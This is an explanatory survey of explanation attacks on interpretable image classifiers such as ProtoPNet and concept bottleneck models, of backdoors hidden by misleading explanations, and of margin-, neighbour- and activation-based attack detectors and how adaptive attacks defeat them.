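
An explanation attack changes the reasons a classifier displays, either by altering the input or by tampering with the model. It can do harm even when the label is correct, because a user such as a doctor may act on the displayed reasons as well as the label. Researchers have studied these attacks most extensively on post-hoc methods, which explain a network that has already been trained. They have also attacked models that are interpretable by design, such as ProtoPNet and its descendants.

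### How ProtoPNet produces its reasons

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That* and tested it mainly on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. The encoder turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a vector of 128 to 512 numbers. A prototype is a single vector of the same length, and each species has ten of them. ProtoPNet measures the distance d from a prototype to the vector in each cell and converts it into a similarity:

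similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + c) )

The tiny constant c prevents division by zero. A prototype's score for the whole photograph is its highest similarity across the 49 cells. For each species, a linear layer then adds up all 2,000 scores, using weights specific to that species. At first, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for all others. A later training step pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the model relies less on what a bird does not look like.

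During training, the encoder learns to place at least one patch of each photograph near a prototype of the correct species and all patches far from prototypes of other species. A step called projection then replaces each prototype with the nearest encoded patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that every prototype corresponds to a real patch that a person can look at. Chen and colleagues proved that projection does not change a prediction if it moves the prototypes only a little and the top species' score was far enough above the others.

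To display a match, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest 5 percent of values. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, it matched the head to a prototype head with a score of 6.499 and the wing to a prototype wing with a score of 4.392. This kind of explanation has little effect on accuracy. With six different encoders, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 points below an ordinary network's to 2.9 points above it.

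The survey *This looks like what?* (2025) gives three reasons why people regard ProtoPNet as inherently interpretable: the decision layer is linear, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but whether the prototypes are meaningful depends on the encoder.

The scoring also gives an attacker some freedom. The model keeps each prototype's highest similarity but not its location, so if a head prototype scores 4 at the bird's head and 1 at its stomach, swapping the two values leaves every class score unchanged. The logarithm makes high scores sensitive to small movements of a vector. If c is negligible, the woodpecker's scores of 6.499 and 4.392 correspond to distances of about 0.04 and 0.11, so moving a vector by 0.07 can remove a third of the score. Because each layer of the encoder mixes information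 from neighbouring areas, a cell's vector depends on much more of the photograph than the box shows.

### Right label, wrong prototype

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked PrototypeDL, an earlier model whose prototypes represent whole images. PrototypeDL measures an encoded digit's distance from 15 prototypes and feeds the distances into a linear layer. The attack used PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 to move each digit away from prototypes of its own class and towards the others, with a penalty for changing the label. The table shows the distances for their five examples.

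| Digit | Nearest prototype of its own class, before | Nearest prototype of its own class, after | Nearest prototype of another class, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 0.94 (a 0) |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.58 (a 2) |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.51 (a 0) |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 1.06 (a 1) |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.76 (a 0) |

Four of the five altered digits were closest to a prototype of the wrong class, and the fifth, a 7, was only slightly closer to a prototype of a 7 than to one of a 1. The model would therefore label an image a 2 but show a 0 as its closest prototype. Across the test set, the altered digits were on average about as far from the prototypes of their own class as from those of the closest other class.

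The label can stay the same because the linear layer weighs all 15 distances. In a strict nearest-prototype classifier such as GLVQ, the label changes as soon as a prototype of another class becomes the closest, so an attacker who keeps the label unchanged can only replace the displayed prototype with another of the same class.

Zheng and colleagues also attacked a self-explaining neural network, which describes each input by a few learned concepts and gives each concept a weight. Its designers had limited how fast the weights could change relative to the concepts, to keep explanations stable. The attack gave a 9 nearly the same concept values as a 2, while the weights hardly changed. In concept values, an altered digit was typically closer to some digit of another class than an unaltered digit was to its nearest neighbour of the same class.

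The designers' limit applies only after the encoder has turned pixels into concepts, and nothing restricts how the concepts change with the pixels. PrototypeDL fully satisfies this limit because its weights never change, but the attack still worked on it. However, the attack budget of 0.3 is large, so these experiments do not show that an imperceptible change would work.

### Moving a head to the stomach

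In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) attacked ProtoPNet on bird photographs with a much smaller perturbation limit of 8/255. They chose a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as the bird's head, and altered the photograph so that the prototype matched somewhere else. In one example, a head prototype matched the bird's stomach with a higher score than it had matched the head. The model still predicted the correct species, and the change was too faint for a person to notice.

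To measure how often this works, they took 200 test photographs that the model classified correctly and attacked the five best-matching prototypes in each, using 40 steps of PGD. They counted a photograph as a success if at least one of the five prototypes now matched another cell better than its original one. They then repeated the test on adversarially trained ProtoPNets. All figures in the table are percentages.

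| Encoder | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Photographs with a moved match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 75.8 | 0.0 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3 | 15.8 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 79.6 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8 | 24.2 | 27.0 |

Adversarial training reduced the attack's success by about two thirds, although it trains the model only to keep its labels. It probably helps because it makes the encoder less sensitive to small changes in general. But it also lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points, and the attack still moved a match in roughly three out of ten photographs.

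The test favors the attacker because it counts a move to any other cell, even one right beside the original, so 99.5 percent does not mean that nearly every match on a head can be moved to the stomach. On the other hand, the adversarial training used only a one-step attack, so a stronger attack adapted to the retrained models might move more matches.

### Evidence that no box can show

Hoffmann and colleagues also found a failure that can occur without an attacker at test time. They saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files, which leaves faint blocky traces, and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. Accuracy was between 80 and 82 percent, depending on the encoder, when the test photographs of the same 100 species were also compressed, and between 45 and 50 percent on the original test photographs.

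The models had learned to use the compression traces to recognise species. But the explanations still showed heads and wings, because a box can only mark a place and compression affects the whole photograph. Removing the traces made the similarity scores of the best matches drop sharply, although the photographs looked almost the same to a person with or without them. The ranking of the prototypes also changed, so the drop was not uniform.

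A model could pick up an irrelevant feature by accident if, for example, a hospital collected its healthy and diseased scans from different machines. Someone who supplies training data could also cause this on purpose. Hoffmann and colleagues largely fixed the problem by compressing a random half of all training images, so that compression no longer indicated the species. Accuracy was then 76 to 78 percent on the original photographs and 75 to 77 percent on the partly compressed set. The similarity scores became steadier, but some still changed with compression. The fix also requires knowing which irrelevant feature the model has picked up.

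### Measuring how stable the matches are

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, replaced hand-picked examples with two scores. The bird dataset records the positions of 15 body parts, such as the eye, breast and leg. For each prototype, the team drew a box of fixed size around its best match in a photograph and listed the parts inside the box. They then added random noise to the photograph and repeated the process. One of the scores, stability, is the percentage of cases in which the two lists are identical.

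ProtoPNet scored between 53.8 and 60.4 percent with five encoders, so noise changed the listed parts at least 39 percent of the time. ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, scored between 19.8 and 28.9 percent. TesNet, which also descends from ProtoPNet, scored highest among the existing models, at 58.2 to 67.5 percent. The criterion is strict, because a slight shift that pushes one part out of the box counts as a failure, but the noise was not chosen to cause harm. Huang and colleagues report consistent results with PGD noise aimed at the prototypes.

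The consistency score measures whether a prototype represents the same body part in different photographs. It counts the prototypes whose box contains the same part in at least 80 percent of the test photographs of their species. Only 15.1 to 31.6 percent of ProtoPNet's prototypes passed. Most prototypes therefore had no fixed meaning for an attacker to change. A user who saw one matched to a wing could not assume that it represented wings in other photographs.

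Huang and colleagues improved both scores by making the encoder's deep layers preserve more of the spatial layout from its early layers, and by letting each prototype count only towards its own species. With ResNet-34, stability rose from ProtoPNet's 53.8 percent to 72.1 percent, and accuracy from 79.2 to 84.0 percent. Unlike adversarial training, this did not reduce clean accuracy. The stability gain is against random noise, however, and may be smaller against an attacker.

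Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested whether the box contains the evidence that produced the match. For each test photograph, they used PGD to reduce the similarity to the best-matching prototype, changing only pixels outside the box. If the match depended only on the pixels inside the box, the similarity would not change.

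The table shows the results before and after the team's repair. "Box displacement" is the percentage of the old and new boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them. "Similarity lost" is the percentage by which the prototype's best score fell. "Accuracy lost" is in percentage points.

| Model | Box displacement | Similarity lost | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 → 8.5 | 23.7 → 1.7 | 8.2 → 2.5 |
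| TesNet | 16.0 → 9.0 | 3.4 → 0.1 | 5.8 → 1.9 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 → 30.0 | 11.2 → 8.4 | 4.8 → 3.8 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 → 20.7 | 6.5 → 1.7 | 12.1 → 4.9 |

The similarity of ProtoPNet's best match fell by nearly a quarter, although nothing inside the box changed. With VGG16, an encoder whose cells draw on a smaller area of the photograph, it fell by only 7.0 percent, which supports the explanation that cells use information from outside the box. TesNet's similarity fell little even without the repair. Removing TesNet's special training terms made no clear difference, so Sacha and colleagues think the reason is its similarity measure, which projects encoded patches onto the prototype instead of using a distance.

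The repair covers random rectangles of the training images with noise or grey. For some models, it also passes each image through the network a second time with everything outside the box hidden, and penalises any change in the similarity map. The second pass adds about 40 percent to training time. ProtoPNet's clean accuracy stayed at about 76 percent, so the repair reduced accuracy much less than adversarial training did. But it addresses a different attack from that of Hoffmann and colleagues, who changed the matched patches themselves. A model that ignores everything outside the box could still be vulnerable to their attack.

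If both papers used the same pixel scale, Sacha and colleagues allowed much larger changes than Hoffmann and colleagues (up to 0.4 per pixel, compared with about 0.03). The results from Sacha and colleagues therefore show how much the models depend on the surroundings, but not that an invisible change would have the same effect.

### Changing the named concepts

A concept bottleneck model gives explanations in words, so a false explanation may be more convincing than a misplaced box. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) presents three attacks that change the predicted concepts without changing the predicted label. An erasure attack pushes the score of a present concept below the threshold at which the model counts it as present. An introduction attack raises the score of an absent concept above that threshold. A confounding attack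 does both at once.

In one example, a model predicts the severity of arthritis in a knee X-ray from concepts such as bone spurs. The attack raises the bone-spur score to a very high value, but the predicted severity stays the same. A doctor might then treat a problem that the patient does not have, and the unchanged severity grade would give no warning.

An attacker can change the explanation without changing the label. For example, a simplified model might add the scores for bone spurs and joint narrowing and predict "moderate" for any total between 0.8 and 1.2. An X-ray that scores 0.2 for spurs and 0.8 for narrowing has a total of 1.0. If the attacker swaps the two scores, the total and the label stay the same. But if a concept counts as present above 0.5, the explanation changes from narrowing without spurs to spurs without narrowing. Real models have many more concepts, which usually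 gives an attacker more combinations of scores that keep the label the same.

How a model learns its concepts also affects how easy they are to change. In sequential training, the concept layer learns first and stays fixed while the final layer learns to predict the label. In joint training, both learn together. Joint training predicts labels better, but Sinha and colleagues found its concepts easier to manipulate on a synthetic digit dataset, bird photographs and medical images. They suggest this is because jointly trained concepts pick up accidental correlations with the labels. Their defence trains the concepts alone for the first half of training and the whole model for the second half, and adds adversarial training aimed at the concepts. They report that this made the concepts more robust.

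*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) rates the original concept bottleneck design as not robust to perturbations. It notes that an attack can change either the input image or the concept scores. Changing the scores requires access to the model's internals or to the controls that let a user correct a concept, so operators need to protect those controls too.

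It is less clear whether a bottleneck makes the label itself easier to change. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compared an ordinary classifier with its concept bottleneck counterpart on different tasks from the same dataset and found that which one was more robust depended on the task. The answer also depends partly on where in the model one measures robustness. The paper used an image generator to alter the images, so its results provide little evidence about pixel attacks such as PGD.

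### Tampering with the model

Baniecki and Biecek study an attacker, such as a dishonest supplier, who can change the model and has full access to it and its data. The attacker must modify a trained model to replace its prototypes, and must influence training to plant a backdoor. Both attacks require much more control than altering an input image does.

The prototype experiments used ProtoViT, a descendant of ProtoPNet with a vision transformer as its encoder. Baniecki and Biecek took models that classify bird species and replaced their prototypes with patches from photographs of cars, or of birds from 13 species that the models do not classify. The table shows the percentage of test birds that each model classified correctly.

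| Encoder | Original prototypes | Other bird species | Car parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

The best model lost only 1.5 points when its prototypes were car parts. One model recognised a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly by matching its eye to a car headlight, with a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4. Other matches were based on colour, such as blue feathers with blue paintwork.

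Chen and colleagues had argued that ProtoPNet's explanations are trustworthy because the model uses them to decide. The altered models do this too, since their scores come from comparisons with car parts. An explanation can therefore accurately describe the calculation without giving a person a sensible reason for the answer. High accuracy does not show that the prototypes are meaningful either.

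Anyone who looked at the full source photographs would easily spot the car parts, although small patches might go unnoticed. The prototypes from other birds are probably the more realistic deception, because a user would need expert knowledge to tell that a plausible beak or wing belonged to the wrong species.

A backdoored model behaves normally unless the input contains a trigger. Baniecki and Biecek planted backdoors in PIP-Net models that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal, using a small mark in the corner of the image as the trigger. Their "disguising" backdoor changes the label but keeps the displayed reasons close to the original ones. Their "red herring" backdoor also changes the reasons, so that they appear to support the wrong label.

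On average, the backdoors changed the label of about 85 percent of images with a trigger. Across the two tasks and three encoders, the disguising version succeeded on 75 to 91 percent and the red herring on 78 to 97 percent. Accuracy on normal images fell by 0 to 6 percentage points. The most successful backdoor, a red herring in a skin-lesion model, worked on 97.3 percent of triggered images and left accuracy on normal images at 87.6 percent, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed it.

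The 85 percent figure measures how often the label changed, whether or not the explanation hid the trigger. In the examples Baniecki and Biecek show, the displayed patches usually leave out the trigger. The researchers measured how far the explanations moved on average but did not ask people to look for the tampering. In some failed cases, the trigger appeared among the displayed patches, which would have revealed the attack. Inspecting all the prototypes beforehand would not help much, because the images illustrating them contain no triggers.

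### How people judge the matches

An explanation attack is harmful only if people believe the explanation. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people believe explanations, using nearly 1,000 participants and four methods. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree showed matching patches, while GradCAM and BagNet showed heatmaps of the image regions that mattered most. Many of the tests used bird species, and the team hid the names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

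In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that it was correct. They found 60 percent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its explanation, and picked the correct one 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The team attributes the trust in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, people's tendency to notice evidence for an answer they have already been given.

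Participants also judged similarity differently from the prototype models, so some matches that counted strongly towards a prediction did not look alike to them. But they valued having an explanation, and wanted a model without one to be 6.2 to 10.9 percent more accurate before they would switch to it.

The models in the study made their mistakes without being attacked, and nobody had designed the explanations to mislead. An attacker who can choose which patches to display could probably persuade more people. However, the participants were not bird experts, and Kim and colleagues simplified ProtoPNet's explanation to the matching patches, leaving out most technical details. A specialist with the full display might reject more bad matches, although pilot tests suggested that too much detail overwhelms people.

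### Defences of interpretable models

Replacing prototypes works only on some designs. PIP-Net has no projection step, so Baniecki and Biecek accept that it is safe from this attack. It learns its prototypes by training the encoder to treat two altered versions of the same image alike. It is still vulnerable to backdoors, which Baniecki and Biecek planted in it.

Baniecki and Biecek consider concept bottleneck models more promising for secure uses. The training data contains a label for each concept, so an attacker cannot simply substitute another concept as with a prototype. A false concept may also be easier to notice, because a user can compare "red wing" with the photograph, although checking for a bone spur on an X-ray takes training. In 2025, Baniecki and Biecek knew of no attempt to plant a backdoor in such a model, so they did not claim that its resistance was proven. Sinha and colleagues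 had already shown that changes to the input can make these models predict the wrong concepts.

The attacks are also a poor argument for returning to opaque networks, because attackers can manipulate the post-hoc explanations people usually use for those networks too. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier findings that small changes to an input can transform a post-hoc explanation without changing the label. Baniecki and Biecek list similar attacks that tamper with the model. They object that users may trust prototype networks more without having any stronger guarantee.

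Building prototypes into the model does not seem to make them more stable, either. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) extracted prototypes from ordinary networks after training and measured them with Huang and colleagues' scores. Across four encoders, these prototypes scored 11 to 24 points higher on stability than those of earlier prototype networks. The stability score measures resistance to noise, not to a deliberate attack.

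*Tell me why* (2025) tries to make misleading explanations easier to recognise. It adapts the stability score to FunnyBirds, a dataset with more precise records of where each body part is, and proposes that each explanation include the fraction of the prediction that the displayed prototypes account for. A low fraction would show that most of the evidence is missing from the display. The fraction would not expose the car prototypes, because they could account for a large share of the score.

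An operator who has the original training photographs could detect prototypes that show car parts or foreign birds by encoding the training set again and looking for each prototype in the results. After projection, every prototype should equal the encoded vector of some training patch from its own species. The check would not be reliable if the attacker had also supplied the photographs. It would also miss a backdoor, because a backdoored model's prototypes can still correspond to genuine training patches.

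## Using internal structure to detect and diagnose attacks

Defenders can use a model's internal structure to detect a suspicious input before anyone acts on its label, or to diagnose why the model has become easy to fool. Detection has to be accurate on individual inputs, and attackers can adapt to it. Diagnosis concerns the whole model and is useful only if it leads to a repair that works.

### Rejecting inputs with a small margin

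The hypothesis margin, which certifies a prototype classifier's predictions, can also detect attacks. Saralajew and colleagues propose rejecting every input whose margin is no larger than the attacker's budget ε. This catches every successful attack within the budget if the model classified the original input correctly.

If an attack of size ε or less changes an input's label, the altered input cannot have a margin above ε. With such a margin, no change of size ε or less could alter its label. But undoing the attack is a change of that size, and it restores the original label.

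In the earlier example, the prototypes are at (0,0) and (4,0) and the input is at (1,0). An attacker with a budget of 1.2 can move the input across the boundary to (2.2,0). Its distances to the prototypes are then 2.2 and 1.8, so the margin is 0.2 and the system rejects the input. To get past a threshold of 1.2, the attacker would have to move the input beyond (3.2,0), a distance of more than 2.2.

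The rule also causes false alarms. For a GLVQ model that measures L-infinity distance on MNIST, a threshold of 0.3 wrongly rejected about 20 percent of unaltered digits. Many of these were ambiguous, and most of the rejected 9s were close to a prototype of a 4. The problem would be worse on photographs. The CIFAR-10 model in the same paper classified 40.65 percent of clean photographs correctly, but only about half of those had a large enough margin at a threshold of 8/255, so the rule would reject the rest.

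The guarantee applies only in the norm the model uses, and only up to the chosen budget. An attacker who exceeds the budget can push an image deep into another class, where its margin is large again. An attacker can also aim for a rejection instead of a wrong label. Moving an input by ε can lower its margin by as much as ε, so only inputs with a margin above 2ε are certain to keep their label and avoid rejection. An operator also can't tell from a rejection whether someone attacked the system or wrote a digit badly.

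### Neighbours at every layer

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) introduces DkNN, a method that looks for signs of an attack in ordinary deep networks by checking whether an input resembles the same class across layers. For example, an attacked picture of a panda may still resemble other pandas in the early layers but school buses in the last one.

DkNN stores the output of every layer for every training image. For a new image x, it finds the 75 training images with the most similar outputs at each layer. It then counts how many of these neighbours disagree with each possible label j:

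α(x, j) = sum over all layers of the number of neighbours whose label is not j

To judge whether a count is unusually high, DkNN compares it with the counts for a calibration set of labelled images that the network did not train on. For each calibration image, it uses the count for the correct label. The support for label j is then

p(x, j) = share of calibration images whose count is at least α(x, j)

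DkNN predicts the label with the most support and reports that support as the prediction's credibility. For example, suppose DkNN finds 300 neighbours across four layers, and 30 of them disagree with the predicted label "6". If 150 of 750 calibration images have at least 30 neighbours that disagree with the image's own label, the credibility is 150/750, or 0.2.

DkNN hardly affected clean accuracy, which was 99.1 percent on MNIST compared with 99.2 for the network alone. It also improved accuracy under attacks that targeted only the network. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy on MNIST rose from 0.7 percent for the network to 94.4 percent for DkNN. This attack makes the smallest change that fools the last layer, so most neighbours in the earlier layers probably still had the correct label. Under an iterative attack related to PGD, with a budget of 0.25, accuracy rose only from 0.7 to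 16.8 percent. However, most of DkNN's wrong predictions had low credibility.

Papernot and McDaniel also tried an adaptive attack, which changed an image until its first-layer output resembled that of an image from another class. They found that it often had to change what the image visibly showed. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner pointed out that an attacker only needs to get enough neighbours from the wrong class, not copy another image's output. Their attack replaces the neighbour count with a smooth function and follows its gradient through all the layers together. On MNIST, with an L-infinity budget of 0.2, DkNN's accuracy was 88.9 percent under the older attack and 17.4 percent under the new one. At 0.3, accuracy fell to zero.

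Rejecting every image with a credibility below 0.1 still stopped most attacks, but 28 percent got through at a budget of 0.2 and 43 percent at 0.3. The share of clean digits that the system accepted and labelled correctly fell from 98.8 to 91.2 percent. With margin rejection at a budget of 0.3, that share was only about 79 percent, but no attack could get through.

Sitawarin and Wagner did not design their attack to raise credibility, so an attack designed to do so would probably pass the threshold more often. In a test that limited the L2 size of the change to about 3.5, DkNN's accuracy was 0.6 percent. The successful attacks had an average credibility of 0.38, compared with 0.66 for clean digits.

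The neighbours can also help explain a mistake. Papernot and McDaniel examined two kinds of error that didn't involve an attacker. In the first, a network gave the label "basketball" to a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football. The photograph's nearest training images in that class showed basketball players, often with a ball in the air. When they cropped out the football, the label changed to "racket" and the neighbours were tennis players, mostly on grass, which suggests that the ball had influenced the first answer. They also found mislabelled test images by looking for cases where DkNN disagreed with the given label but had high credibility.

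Another detector, Attacks Meet Interpretability, checks whether a face-recognition network relies on features that people recognise. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025), the detector strengthens the units linked to features such as the eyes and nose, weakens the others, and flags the image if the prediction changes. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, found that the detector caught none of the attacked images at an L-infinity budget of 0.01 and wrongly flagged 9.9 percent of unaltered ones. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) reports that the detector still worked against Carlini's attack with a different setting, but is very sensitive to its settings.

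### Measuring how close the categories are

Cairns and colleagues tried to diagnose why Fuzzy ARTMAP remains fragile after adversarial training. They calculated how close categories of different classes are to each other, a calculation that requires only the category weights and no stored training data.

Their measure represents each category by a box in the coded space, where an input with n features has 2n numbers. The box runs from the category's weights w up to 1 in every coordinate. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the overlap between categories j and k is

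overlap = |1 − max(wⱼ, wₖ)| / min(|1 − wⱼ|, |1 − wₖ|)

The maximum in the numerator takes the larger of each pair of weights, and the bars again mean summing the result. The minimum separation is the smallest value of 1 − overlap among all pairs of categories from different classes.

On the USPS digits, selective adversarial training reduced the minimum separation from 0.036 to 0.008, while the number of categories grew from 6,058 to 11,434. Cairns and colleagues call this separation collapse, in which categories of different classes increasingly overlap.

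That description is misleading because the diagnostic box is not the category's own hyperbox. Every diagnostic box extends to 1 in every coordinate, so they all share a corner and usually overlap heavily, even when the hyperboxes do not touch. In the earlier two-feature example, the class-1 and class-2 hyperboxes were 0.1 apart, with weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5). These weights give an overlap of 2.0/2.2, or 0.91, and a separation of 0.09.

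Rewriting the formula in terms of the actual hyperboxes makes it clearer what the indicator measures. If the size of a box is the sum of its side lengths, then

separation = (size of the smallest box containing both − size of the larger box) / (n + size of the smaller box)

In the example, this is (0.6 − 0.4)/(2 + 0.2), again 0.09. The separation therefore depends on how much the larger box would have to grow to contain the smaller one. It is zero if the smaller box is inside the larger one, but it can be positive whether or not the two boxes intersect. USPS images have 256 pixels, so for the closest pair of categories, the required growth summed over all pixels fell from about 9 or 10 to about 2.

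This large drop is weak evidence that the model became more fragile. The indicator depends on a single pair of categories, and the number of pairs more than tripled. Attacked images also tend to resemble another class, so the new categories that learn them are probably close to that class's boxes. On USPS, selective training slightly improved average accuracy under attack, from 21.7 to about 25 percent, even though separation fell by 78 percent.

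Cairns and colleagues argue that the collapse mainly harms robustness at large budgets. At a budget of 0.30, online selective training kept only 2.6 percent accuracy, while ordinary online adversarial training kept 10.6 percent. But they report separation only before and after selective training on this one dataset, so it is unclear whether ordinary online training kept the categories further apart.

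### Why the overlap rule changed nothing

The diagnosis suggested a rule for choosing between stretching an existing category to include an attacked image and creating a new category. Under this rule, the model finds the category of the correct class with the highest choice score. If stretching that category would make it overlap any category of another class by more than a threshold, the model creates a new category instead. The table shows the results on USPS, averaged over attack budgets from 0.05 to 0.35.

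| Training | Stretches allowed | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap rule, threshold 0.001 to 0.1 | none | 26.2% |
| Overlap rule, threshold 0.5 | about 23% | 11.9% |
| Overlap rule, threshold 1.0 (no effective limit) | about 83% | 15.9% |
| Ordinary online adversarial training | no overlap rule | 25.9% |

At every threshold up to 0.1, the rule blocked every stretch, so the model always created a new category. According to Cairns and colleagues, the results are so similar to those of ordinary online adversarial training because both methods take this path. They say the stretches were blocked because attacked images lie where stretching a box would take it across class boundaries.

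The formula suggests a simpler reason, which is that the rule would have blocked almost any stretch, whether or not it crossed a class boundary. For an overlap of 0.1 or less, the larger box would have to grow by at least 90 percent of the full pixel range, averaged over all pixels, to contain the other. Handwritten digits share too much background to be that different, and the condition would also have to hold for every category of every other class.

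Results with the looser thresholds show that stretching hyperboxes to include attacked images was harmful here. But the rule was poor at identifying which stretches to avoid. A threshold of 0.5 allowed far fewer stretches than having no effective limit, yet gave worse results. Cairns and colleagues suggest blocking only stretches that increase the overlap between classes. Another option would be to measure the overlap between the actual hyperboxes, but they tested neither approach.

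### When attacked inputs match better than clean ones

Fuzzy ARTMAP's match score, which measures how well an input fits a category, can be used to flag attacks. On USPS, before adversarial training, clean images had an average match of 0.997 and attacked images 0.987. A detector that rejects low matches had an AUC of 0.72. Here, AUC is the probability that a random attacked input has a lower match score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

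After selective adversarial training, the order reversed, with an average match of 0.983 for attacked images and 0.968 for clean ones. The AUC fell to 0.38, so an operator who kept rejecting low matches would tend to reject clean images before attacked ones. Reversing the rule would raise the AUC to 0.62, so the signal had also weakened.

Cairns and colleagues give a short argument for why a higher match need not mean a more reliable label. Suppose the model learns an attacked image with coded form I by stretching a category with weights w. The new weights are w ∧ I, where ∧ takes the smaller number of each pair, and

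I ∧ (w ∧ I) = I ∧ w

The match score depends only on this quantity, so the image matches the category as well as before. If the model creates a new category instead, that category's weights equal I and the match is 1, the maximum. Learning an attacked image therefore never lowers its match with the category that learns it. But the category that wins on choice score determines the label, and it may belong to the wrong class even if the match is high.

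In the earlier example with two boxes, the attacked input matched its new, wrong category better than the clean input had matched the right one. This shows that match can be misleading, but it can happen without adversarial training, so it does not explain why training reversed the averages on USPS.

The reversal may occur because learning attacked images stretches some boxes. A clean image inside a stretched box still gives that box a choice score of almost 1, but its match is lower because match falls as the box grows. An attacked image may land close to a small new box and match it very well. Cairns and colleagues likewise attribute the reversal to selective updates, new categories and changes in which category wins, but they did not test these causes separately.

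They recommend choosing a new rejection threshold for each trained model. If a model keeps learning from streaming data, operators might have to repeat this regularly with new attacked examples. Even the original AUC of 0.72 may be optimistic, because the attack was designed only to change the label, not to keep the match score high.

### Detectors for ordinary networks

The internal activity of ordinary networks can also reveal attacks. In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026) record which units an image activates and how those units are connected, then train a second network to recognise the patterns that attacks produce. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was above 0.99 for each of six attacks, and it stayed that high when the detector was trained on white-box attacks and tested on black-box ones, or the reverse. This is far better than Fuzzy ARTMAP's match score, but the attacks' perturbation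 budget was as high as 0.3, almost ten times the usual 8/255, which probably made them easier to detect. Extracting the record took 16 to 21 seconds per image. Ben Hmida and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade the detector.

A designer can also add a detection signal to a trained network. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) edits CLIP, a model that links images and text, so that the response along one internal direction is near zero for clean images and much larger for attacked ones. Before the edit, the responses to clean and attacked images overlapped substantially.

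*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) tracks how an image's apparent class changes from layer to layer, an idea similar to DkNN's. When it detects an attack, it takes a vote among the middle layers to recover the correct label. *FeatureLens* (2025) detects attacks from features of the image alone, without using the classifier's internals. Its detector is meant to be interpretable even when the classifier is not.

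*GraphRectify* (2026) notes that many detectors fail once an attacker takes them into account. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) measured this in *Learning to Verify* by attacking the classifier and each detector together, with perturbations limited to 8/255 in L-infinity norm. The table shows the AUC on CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and STL-10 (photographs).

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
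|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Energy, which combines all class scores | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Distance from class averages of the activations | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Classifier trained on the activations | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Adversarially trained verifier | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

An AUC near zero means that the detector scored almost every attacked image as less suspicious than the clean ones. The detector based on distances from class averages works much like a deep prototype network that rejects inputs far from every prototype. The detector's failure suggests that distances in an ordinary encoded space are no safer for detecting attacks than for classifying images.

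The verifier is a second network that trains on images altered to fool both it and the classifier. It rejects an image if it gives the classifier's label a low probability. With the threshold set to reject about 5 percent of clean images, it accepted 57 percent of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. It accepted 96 percent when the attack could change each image by an L2 distance of up to 3.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also used patterns of internal activations to make the training attacks harder to detect. These patterns helped the verifier classify clean images but did not improve detection, and its detection AUC on CIFAR-10 was slightly higher without them, at 0.83. Training against adaptive attacks mattered far more for detection. In a separate test, removing this adversarial training lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.01.

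None of these studies compares an interpretable classifier's warning signal with a black-box detector on the same data under equally strong adaptive attacks. Margin rejection has the clearest measured advantage, because no attack within its norm and budget can evade it. That guarantee comes from a limit on how fast distances can change, not from prototypes that people can inspect, so a Lipschitz network could use the same rule and reject every input whose certificate does not exceed ε.

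There is even less to compare for diagnosis. Cairns and colleagues argue that Fuzzy ARTMAP's weights directly provide the kind of geometric measurement that ordinary networks would need extra probes to obtain. This is plausible, but the one repair they based on such a measurement gave no benefit. Ben Hmida and colleagues suggest saving their activation records so that investigators can study an attack afterwards, but did not test whether the records would help find its cause.
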